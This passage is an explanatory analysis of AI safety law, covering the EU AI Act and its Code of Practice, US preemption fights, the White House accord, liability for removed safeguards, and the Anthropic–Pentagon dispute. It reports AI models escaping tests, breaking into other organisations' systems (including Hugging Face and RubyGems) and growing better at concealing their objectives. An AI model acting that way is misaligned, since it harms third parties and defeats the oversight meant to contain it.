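The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't repeal SB 53, so agencies would have to persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal law overrides the statute.

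The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, has opened an inquiry into whether it can preempt state AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta calls this "a dangerous overreach" in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

Congress has much clearer authority, and SB 53, by its own terms, doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. Some California members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 still prefer a federal approach. Ro Khanna told Mission Local that he wants a federal AI Safety Institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the Hugging Face attack.

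Anthropic has been lobbying for its own bill, and Politico published a confidential draft on 16 October 2026. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (The Next Web, October 2026). Under the draft, evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this part "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

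The draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public position. In its published policy framework, Anthropic says that Congress shouldn't preempt state law without a rigorous federal regime at least as strong as the measures the company proposes. Even then, Anthropic says, Congress should preempt state law only in specific areas such as catastrophic-risk testing, and courts should leave state law in place where a preemption clause is ambiguous.

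A federal law could be stronger than SB 53 in some respects. Even the leaked draft would let the government block a model in an emergency, which SB 53 doesn't allow. But Congress could also remove the duty to follow a published framework, which gives the state laws most of their force. In December 2025, Anthropic proposed that federal law make it illegal to lie about compliance with a framework. SB 53 also makes it illegal to break the framework. If a federal law replaced the state laws and banned only lying, a company could release a model without the safeguards it had promised, admit it, and face no penalty.

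## What does European Union law require?

Congress could override California's AI law, SB 53, but not the European Union's AI Act, which applies to American developers that offer their models in Europe. SB 53 requires large developers to write a plan and follow it. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks their models pose, and a regulator can decide that they haven't done enough. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

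### Which models does the Act cover?

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. California's threshold is ten times higher, so the European presumption covers a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, but SB 53 does not. Many of the Claude models that fell below California's threshold in 2026 may be between the two thresholds.

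The European threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover too many models. The independent experts who drafted the EU's safety code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. They suggest that the Commission raise it, consider abilities as well as computing power, or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

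Under Article 55 of the Act, the developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to break its safeguards. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Claude Opus 4 is one of these older models.

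### How the Code of Practice fills in the duties

Article 55 is short and may leave a developer unsure how much testing or security is enough. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed answer in ten commitments. The first is to write a "state-of-the-art" framework for managing systemic risk and send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

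The framework looks much like a scaling policy, and GovAI says the companies' own policies served as a foundation for the European rules. But the Code is more specific about what the framework must contain. For each main risk, the developer must define measurable tiers of ability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describe the safeguards each tier requires. It must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier reached so far.

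Developers can choose only some of the risks they cover, because the Code requires every signatory to cover four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. This probably explains why OpenAI's compliance framework, which is also the public summary of its European framework, covers manipulation. OpenAI's approach to manipulation is still exploratory, so it is unclear whether it has the measurable tiers that the Code requires yet.

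Before releasing a model, the developer must send the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risk is acceptable and what would make that argument fail. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The AI Office can ask for more samples. It could use the samples to check, for instance, whether a model scored low because it lacks an ability or because the test was badly designed. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first.

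GovAI thinks Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the same information as these Model Reports. They differ mainly in who can see that information. Anthropic decides what to remove from the public version of a Risk Report, but a signatory can withhold material in a Model Report from the AI Office only when national security law requires it. The public receives only a summary of the Model Report, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

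Some of the Code's other measures deal with weaknesses in the voluntary policies:

- **Outside testers.** Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings responsibly, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.
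- **Conflicts of interest.** The Code offers a model structure in which the executive who monitors risk is not also in charge of research or products. At Anthropic, Kaplan has been both Responsible Scaling Officer and chief science officer. Companies may choose another structure, but they would have to show that it works.
- **Security.** Developers must say which attackers they intend to stop, and the list has to include insiders. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard in 2025. It could still do so if it protected its models against less skilled ones and could show that this was appropriate.

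### Reporting incidents within days

The deadline for a first report depends on the harm and is counted from the day the developer learns that its model was directly or indirectly involved.

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
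| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Developers must make a first report even if they think it only reasonably likely that their model caused the incident. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report, with an analysis of the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

These rules would cover the attack on Hugging Face much more clearly than SB 53 does, because a serious breach counts even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI publicly identified its models as the source of the attack on 21 July 2026, so it would have had until 26 July at the latest to report it. OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

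In May, OpenAI's models had escaped another test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that EU officials have admitted that OpenAI never submitted the report the Act required. The Act's clear reporting deadline helps only if the regulator finds out when a company misses it.

### What does signing the Code change?

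The Code is voluntary, although Article 55 is binding. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories can show they comply with the Act by following the Code, which should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the Act. A signatory that departs from the Code might still persuade the Commission that it met Article 55 in another way.

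The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and Mistral. Many of the others are smaller developers that may never train a model large enough for the safety chapter to apply. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list.

A company that hasn't signed the Code must show by "alternative adequate means" that it complies. Meta, for example, could submit its own scaling policy with test results and explain how they satisfy each part of Article 55. It would have more freedom than a signatory, since the Code's tiers and five-day deadline would not bind it directly. But it would have no agreed standard to point to if the Commission found its safeguards inadequate.

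### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic removed the pause commitment from its RSP in February 2026. But it has signed the Code, under which a developer may "only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if it has determined that the systemic risk is acceptable. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the risk before going ahead. It may also have to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

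If Anthropic found that a new model posed an unacceptable risk while a careless competitor was about to release a similar one, the RSP would let Anthropic go ahead as long as it disclosed the danger. The Code has no such exception, so Anthropic would have to reduce the risk first.

Anthropic might reply that the risk is acceptable because its model adds little to the danger already posed by the competitor's. The Code lets each company define acceptable risk, so it doesn't rule out this argument. But the company would have to justify its standard in writing and allow a margin for error. The AI Office could also reject its reasoning, whereas a scaling policy gives no outsider that power.

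The Code also goes further than OpenAI's compliance framework, which contains no promise to stop development. A developer that wanted to continue development could try to avoid the European rule by never offering the model in the EU. It would lose European customers for that model but could still sell it elsewhere and use it for research.

### What can the Commission do to a developer?

Only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models and impose fines under them, as the law firm Freshfields explains. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and customers and rival companies can complain.

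The Commission can demand documents and information, and can require access to a model so that it can run its own evaluations. It can also tell a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The grounds include giving the Commission misleading information and refusing it access to a model, so a company can be fined for obstructing an inquiry even if its safeguards were good.

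For a developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, a fine of 3 percent would be $600 million. California can seek at most $1 million per violation of SB 53, so a court there would have to find 600 violations and impose the maximum for each to reach the same total. The €15 million alternative matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, for which 3 percent is less than €15 million.

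These are maximums, and the Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules. Its ability to find violations depends heavily on its staff. In 2025 the Code's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and complained that nobody there was assigned to follow developments in frontier AI. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office still needs more resources, expertise and political support.

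### The first inquiries

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily after their models broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews reporting summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring models in use. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

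The Commission's next step may be to open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that these could begin that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The reported plans do not include Google, which disclosed in September that a Gemini model had also entered three companies' systems during a test.

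### Does the Act reach a model that is still in testing?

The companies' best defence may be that the Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market or into service. The break-ins happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over them. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a company puts something on the market.

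The Commission interprets the duties more broadly and told Soares that they last "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code supports the Commission's reading, because signatories agree to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities that legislators excluded.

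The exclusion has an exception for tests in real-world conditions. The Act defines such a test as a trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data about a system, which fits a deliberate experiment better than the models' accidental escape into the real world.

The Commission's case is stronger for a model that was already available in Europe, because the exclusion covers only work done before its release there, and weakest for a model that is never released there. Even if the Commission wins the argument, withdrawing a model from the market has no effect on one that exists only inside the company. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests that regulators specify safeguards for these cases, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem.

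Timing could cause another dispute. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July 2026, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. OpenAI might argue that it can't be punished for what it did before August. That argument would not excuse a misleading answer to the requests the Commission has sent since then.

If the exemption covers these tests, SB 53 will be the clearer law on this point because it expressly covers internal use, though its penalties are much smaller.

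### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also requires developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The threshold is 10^26 operations, as in California. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large developer would have little financial reason to comply, although the ministry can also order it to correct a violation.

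China's 2023 rules for generative AI apply to services offered to the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules mainly govern a model's output and don't require capability thresholds or a plan for catastrophic risk. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is only guidance. Neither document required Zhipu to publish the safety framework it had promised at Seoul.

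## What binds a developer where no AI statute applies?

State and European AI laws don't cover smaller models, and the state laws rarely cover promises a company makes only in its voluntary policy. The White House has negotiated an accord that addresses some of the same risks but carries no penalties. Under older laws, an AI company can still be liable, like any other business, if it misleads its customers or carelessly injures someone.

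### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that Microsoft, which is developing its own models, didn't sign.

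The accord is less than 400 words long and calls for four layers of control at each company, as summarised in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The company must monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that the models don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them. None of the layers sets a capability threshold or specifies when a company should delay a release.

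The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", also has no penalty for a company that ignores it. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse. He left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has the most experience with companies that break public promises.

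The companies did not agree on dates until December. By 31 December each must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls, and by 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitment to a board review is even weaker. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed to" the minimum standards but only "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January.

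The best arguments for the accord are that it was reached quickly and that it includes companies, such as Google, Meta and xAI, that had promised little on outside audits. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor, says in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) that it balances regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety. According to the accord, its steps might eventually become law. Its dates also make it easier to check, because on 1 January anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are.

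Critics doubt that this will change much. The French lawyer Eric Barbry thinks companies can't simply ignore such a code, but he asked who would punish them for breaking it and noted that an audit doesn't stop a model from hacking anyone. Musk, who signed the accord, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what counts as independent. A company could hire a firm to review controls it had helped the company design. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would profit from stricter standards, but she is right that these definitions are missing. Even Anthropic's voluntary rules for choosing reviewers are much more specific.

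Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the harm. Some of that liability already exists.

### A safeguard that disappears

Suppose a developer's voluntary policy says, "We will maintain classifiers that block help with biological weapons." In March it releases a new model without them, because they are expensive to run and annoy legitimate scientists. It tells nobody and leaves the policy on its website. A journalist finds out in June.

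The model is too small for the state AI laws to cover, and the developer doesn't offer it in Europe. The developer's shares trade on a stock exchange. Like Anthropic, it is a Delaware public benefit corporation based in California.

No court seems to have ruled on a scaling policy yet. The first to do so would probably start from the many decided cases about companies that broke promises on privacy, factory conditions or safety.

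### Did the company deceive its customers?

The FTC can act against deceptive business practices under a federal law that private citizens can't sue under. Under its 1983 policy on deception, it has to show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

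From March to June, anyone who read the policy before buying access to the new model got a false description of the model, even if the developer was sincere when it wrote the policy. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but the developer would probably argue that customers don't choose a chatbot for its biological safeguards. That may be true of most subscribers, though less so of a university or a hospital.

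For a first offence, the FTC can usually get only an order to stop. The Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) made it harder for the agency to recover money for consumers. Breaking an order is much more expensive. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating that settlement. The FTC could therefore make a voluntary safety promise binding, but only after the developer had broken it once.

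State attorneys general enforce similar laws and can often seek penalties straight away. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 10,000 misled customers as a violation, the maximum would be $25 million, or 25 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation. Courts sometimes count this way. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on the number of misleading communications.

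Customers can sue under the same California law if they lost money or property because of the deception. Until California's voters changed the law in 2004, campaigners could sue without any loss of their own, as Marc Kasky did when he accused Nike of making false statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that free-speech law protected its statements as part of a public debate. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that they were commercial speech, so Nike could be liable if they were false. Nike settled in 2003. An AI company that called its scaling policy a contribution to public debate would have to contend with this ruling.

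A developer can defeat a deception claim with a clear qualification, such as "we may remove this safeguard at any time without notice". The qualification must appear where customers will see it, since the FTC warns that fine print may not correct a misleading claim. Anthropic's old promise to pause would have been vulnerable on this point because its exception was in a footnote.

### Did it mislead its investors?

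Investors have two main ways to sue. Section 11 of the Securities Act covers the registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. People who bought those shares can sue if the document contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission when it took effect. They don't have to prove that the company knew. Rule 10b-5 is broader and covers any public statement, including a scaling policy, but investors must show that the company lied or was reckless, that they relied on the statement and that it caused their loss.

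Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026. The last amendment before it took effect, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated 17 November. The statement took effect the next day, when Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total.

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warns that its models may advance faster than its ability to develop and test safety measures for them, and discloses break-ins by its models during tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, adds that the company may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are, because they have become better at concealing their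 objectives. Anthropic also told investors that its safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk as it prepares*).

An investor who has read all this can hardly claim that they thought the safeguards were reliable. The defence Congress created for companies' forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings, but courts have developed a similar one, under which specific warnings can stop a forecast from being misleading. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Securities law encourages this because it protects people who overpay for shares, not people harmed by a model.

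A risk warning doesn't protect a company if it describes something as a possibility when it has already happened. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue because Google's parent company had warned of possible privacy failures without disclosing one it had already found. Anthropic's lawyers seem to have learned from such cases. They wrote that safeguards "have been" circumvented, and in early November they updated the warning about faster research to say the acceleration had already happened. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) also reports new text on AI safety in the amended filing.

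In the example, investors' legal options depend mostly on when the developer switched off the classifiers. If it had already done so when it told investors in its registration statement that it maintained them, buyers would have a strong claim under Section 11. If it switched them off four months later, the statement was true when it took effect, and investors would have to sue under Rule 10b-5. They could point to the policy the developer left on its website, but they would have to show that executives knew it was no longer true. A warning that safeguards "may fail to operate as intended" wouldn't help the developer much, because it had switched the classifiers off on purpose.

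Investors who sue over a company's promise must also show that it was specific enough to be false. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive broke the company's ethics code, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that such a code is "inherently aspirational" and doesn't guarantee that everyone follows it. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, however, a judge let investors sue the company over its claims to put safety first and its reported accident rates. Massey's new owner settled for $265 million.

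The statement "We will maintain classifiers" is at least as specific as Massey's claims. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) refers to "our commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility", a phrase more like the language of Hewlett-Packard's code.

If the news about the classifiers cut the developer's share price by 5 percent, and its offering had been the size of Anthropic's, buyers would lose $4.15 on each $83 share, or about $4.1 billion in total. They could recover the full amount under Section 11 only if they still held all the shares and the developer couldn't show that something else caused part of the fall.

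### Did it break a contract?

A customer can sue for breach of contract if the developer's scaling policy is part of the contract, as it might be when a drug company negotiates its own terms. The customer must prove that the developer broke the policy and that the breach caused a loss. The usual remedy is money, perhaps a partial refund. A court is unlikely to order the developer to restore a safeguard, such as classifiers it has switched off.

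Most customers accept standard terms and may never have seen the developer's scaling policy. Northwest Airlines gave passengers' data to NASA for research despite a privacy policy on its website. A federal court in Minnesota rejected the passengers' contract claim in 2004, treating the privacy policy as a general statement rather than a contract. The court also noted that the passengers didn't claim to have read it.

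Outsiders have even less success in court. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009), workers at foreign factories sued because Wal-Mart hadn't enforced the labour standards in its contracts with their employers. The appeals court found that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect the factories but had never promised to do so. Similarly, a developer that writes that it "may" test its safeguards has kept the option to test them without promising to.

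Somebody without a contract can sometimes enforce a company's promise by showing that they reasonably relied on it and that it would be unjust to let the company break it. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend posted fake profiles of her on Yahoo, and a Yahoo employee told her personally that the company would take care of them. It didn't, and in 2009 an appeals court let her claim go ahead on this basis. But the court said that a general monitoring policy wouldn't have been enough, and that Yahoo could avoid liability by disclaiming any intention to be bound. A published scaling policy looks much more like a general policy than a personal assurance.

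Employees who joined the developer because of its safety promises might have a better argument. Pacific Bell, a telephone company, told its managers that it would keep a job-security policy unless its business changed materially, but later ended the policy. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court ruled that a company can withdraw an indefinite policy after a reasonable time if it gives reasonable notice and does not take away benefits employees have already earned. The developer in the example gave no notice, but its employees would still have to prove that the policy was part of their employment contract and that they had lost something by relying on it.

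### Did the directors fail in their duties?

The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and the company's stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not the public, can sue to enforce the directors' duty.

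They must also own at least 2 percent of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million buys about 24,100 Anthropic shares, which a modest pension fund could afford. By listing its shares, Anthropic made this duty much easier for shareholders to invoke.

Such a suit would be hard to win, because directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that some person of sound judgement could approve. No published decision seems to have held directors liable for getting the balance wrong. A board could defend removing an expensive classifier on the ground that it had been blocking scientists, and a board that kept the classifier would be just as safe. The rule therefore protects cautious directors from shareholders who want higher profits without requiring directors to be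 cautious.

Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to supervise the company. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's highest court allowed such a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. The company's contaminated products had killed three people. A similar case over the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX settled for $237.5 million, which went to Boeing itself, as damages in such suits normally do.

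Shareholders who sue directors for failing to oversee a company must show bad faith, for example that the directors made no attempt to monitor a central danger or knowingly ignored a warning. Delaware's courts have been reluctant to punish directors for misjudging ordinary business risks. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages. Food and aircraft companies have safety laws to comply with, but where no AI statute applies, a developer's directors could argue that they had no such law to monitor compliance with.

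In the example, the directors would probably escape liability if management never told them about the classifiers. They would be at greater risk if they had received an employee's complaint in April and done nothing. Regular reports to the board on such complaints, like those the RSP requires, make it harder for directors to say they didn't know. Under a 2023 ruling about McDonald's, officers can be liable too, so a shareholder could sue the executive in charge of the scaling policy.

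Anthropic's public shareholders have little power to replace its directors. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and a company set up by the co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes for the remaining seats. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Public shareholders lack that power, so a lawsuit may be their strongest tool.

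### Did it carelessly injure someone?

Suppose that in May, before the journalist's discovery, somebody used the model to make a biological weapon that killed several people. Their families could sue for negligence. They would have to prove that the developer owed the victims a duty of care, that it didn't take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused the deaths.

The developer might argue that it owed nothing to strangers attacked by a criminal. Courts sometimes reject this defence when a company could have foreseen the crime. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss claims against airlines and airport security companies by people harmed on the ground. An AI developer that tests its models for exactly this danger will find it hard to call the attack unforeseeable. In its registration statement, Anthropic protects itself against claims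 by investors by warning that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance to malicious actors" who want such weapons. Victims of an attack could cite that warning as evidence that the company foresaw the danger.

The scaling policy would be useful evidence of what reasonable care required. California's Supreme Court held in 1968, in a case about a police driver, that a jury may consider an employer's own safety rules. But breaking those rules doesn't prove negligence. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a wet floor, and the trial judge told jurors to treat Wal-Mart's rules as a sign of what it considered ordinary care. Indiana's Supreme Court overturned the verdict because a company may choose to be more careful than the law requires. If its own rules set the legal standard, a company would be safer having none. An AI developer would argue that its policy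 also exceeds what the law requires, and Anthropic has already described the RSP as going beyond its legal duties.

The developer couldn't excuse itself just by showing that its competitors had no classifiers either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, even though few tug operators supplied them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

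Careless competitors could still help the developer on causation. Suppose the classifiers would have stopped the attacker with 90 percent probability, but half of the attackers they stopped would have succeeded with another company's model. The chance that the classifiers would have prevented the deaths is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 percent. The families would narrowly lose, because they have to show that the classifiers would more likely than not have prevented the deaths. The marginal risk argument could therefore defeat the claim even if the developer had behaved badly.

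Negligence law also offers little to victims who lose only money. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses couldn't recover income they lost after a gas leak near Los Angeles forced thousands of residents to leave their homes. A court might likewise deny recovery to a company whose customers stayed away after an AI-assisted attack. And the threat of damages can't fully deter a developer if the harm would exceed what it could ever pay. Anthropic warns in its filing that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

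Plaintiffs may prefer to sue under a law that doesn't depend on the company's policy. OpenAI faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face. Duball reports that the suit is based on California's law against unauthorised access to computers.

### If the policy said "aim to"

The developer could have written, "We aim to maintain classifiers that block help with biological weapons." That wording would give it a much stronger defense against some legal claims than against others.

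| Claim | Who can sue | "We will maintain" | "We aim to maintain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | FTC, state attorneys general, customers who lost money | Strong | Weaker, but good if the developer had stopped trying |
| Securities | Investors who lost money | Good if the statement was false when made | Weak unless the developer had stopped trying |
| Contract | Customers whose contract includes the policy | Strong, but only for their own losses | A promise to make an effort, at most |
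| Directors' duties | Shareholders with a large enough stake, for the balancing duty | Weak unless directors ignored a warning | Much the same |
| Negligence | People who were injured, or their families | The policy is useful evidence | Slightly weaker evidence |

The phrase "aim to" protects a developer that tries and fails. If an engineer's mistake had disabled the classifiers, the developer could truthfully say it still aimed to maintain them. In the example, the developer switched them off on purpose and had no plan to restore them, so it no longer had the aim it was advertising.

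In 2024 the District of Columbia's highest court held that even aspirational statements can mislead consumers about what a company is doing. Coca-Cola had published environmental goals, such as making all its packaging recyclable by 2025, and an environmental group sued, accusing it of remaining a huge source of plastic pollution. A trial judge dismissed the suit partly because the statements were aspirational. The higher court revived it but didn't decide whether Coca-Cola had misled anyone. The District also lets some nonprofits sue on behalf of consumers, which California no longer does.

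Investors could make a similar argument. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. But the statement can be false if the company doesn't hold the opinion, and it can mislead investors if it omits facts that undermine the opinion. Courts would probably treat a stated aim similarly. Investors would need evidence of what executives intended, such as an email ordering staff to remove the classifiers for good.

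A policy's wording matters least in a negligence claim, because the victims never agreed to the policy and a court would ask what a reasonable developer would have done. A phrase like "aim to" might make the policy look less like an accepted minimum, but the developer would still have to explain why it removed a safeguard it had thought worth having.

A developer could protect itself better by changing the policy openly before the release. New customers and investors would then have accurate information, and only parties with existing contracts might still have a claim. The developer would avoid breaking a promise, but the change wouldn't make the public any safer.

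Anthropic's actual promise, to maintain its safeguards or report noteworthy departures, falls between the two wordings. If Anthropic removed a classifier in March and disclosed this in a Risk Report in June, customers who signed up in April would have to argue that it had misled them by not disclosing the removal sooner.

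## What happens when a government uses the model?

When a government agency buys a frontier model, the private company that developed it has already made many of the important decisions about it. The company decided to train the model, chose who may use it, and taught it to refuse some requests. It may also run classifiers that block other requests. Its contract with the agency lists things the agency must not do with the model.

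A scaling policy mainly covers whether a model is safe enough to release and which safeguards it needs against a catastrophe. A separate usage policy limits what customers may do, which Anthropic describes in the RSP as a way of dealing with other concerns. The largest dispute so far over government use of a model, between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, was about the usage policy.

### Two limits the Pentagon rejected

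Much of what the public knows about the dispute comes from court papers, especially the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

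The department mostly used Claude Gov, a version for national security work with a looser usage policy than the commercial version. The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two prohibitions. It couldn't see what the department asked Claude, and the monitoring in Claude Gov could neither report to the company nor block anything.

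In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Amodei wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

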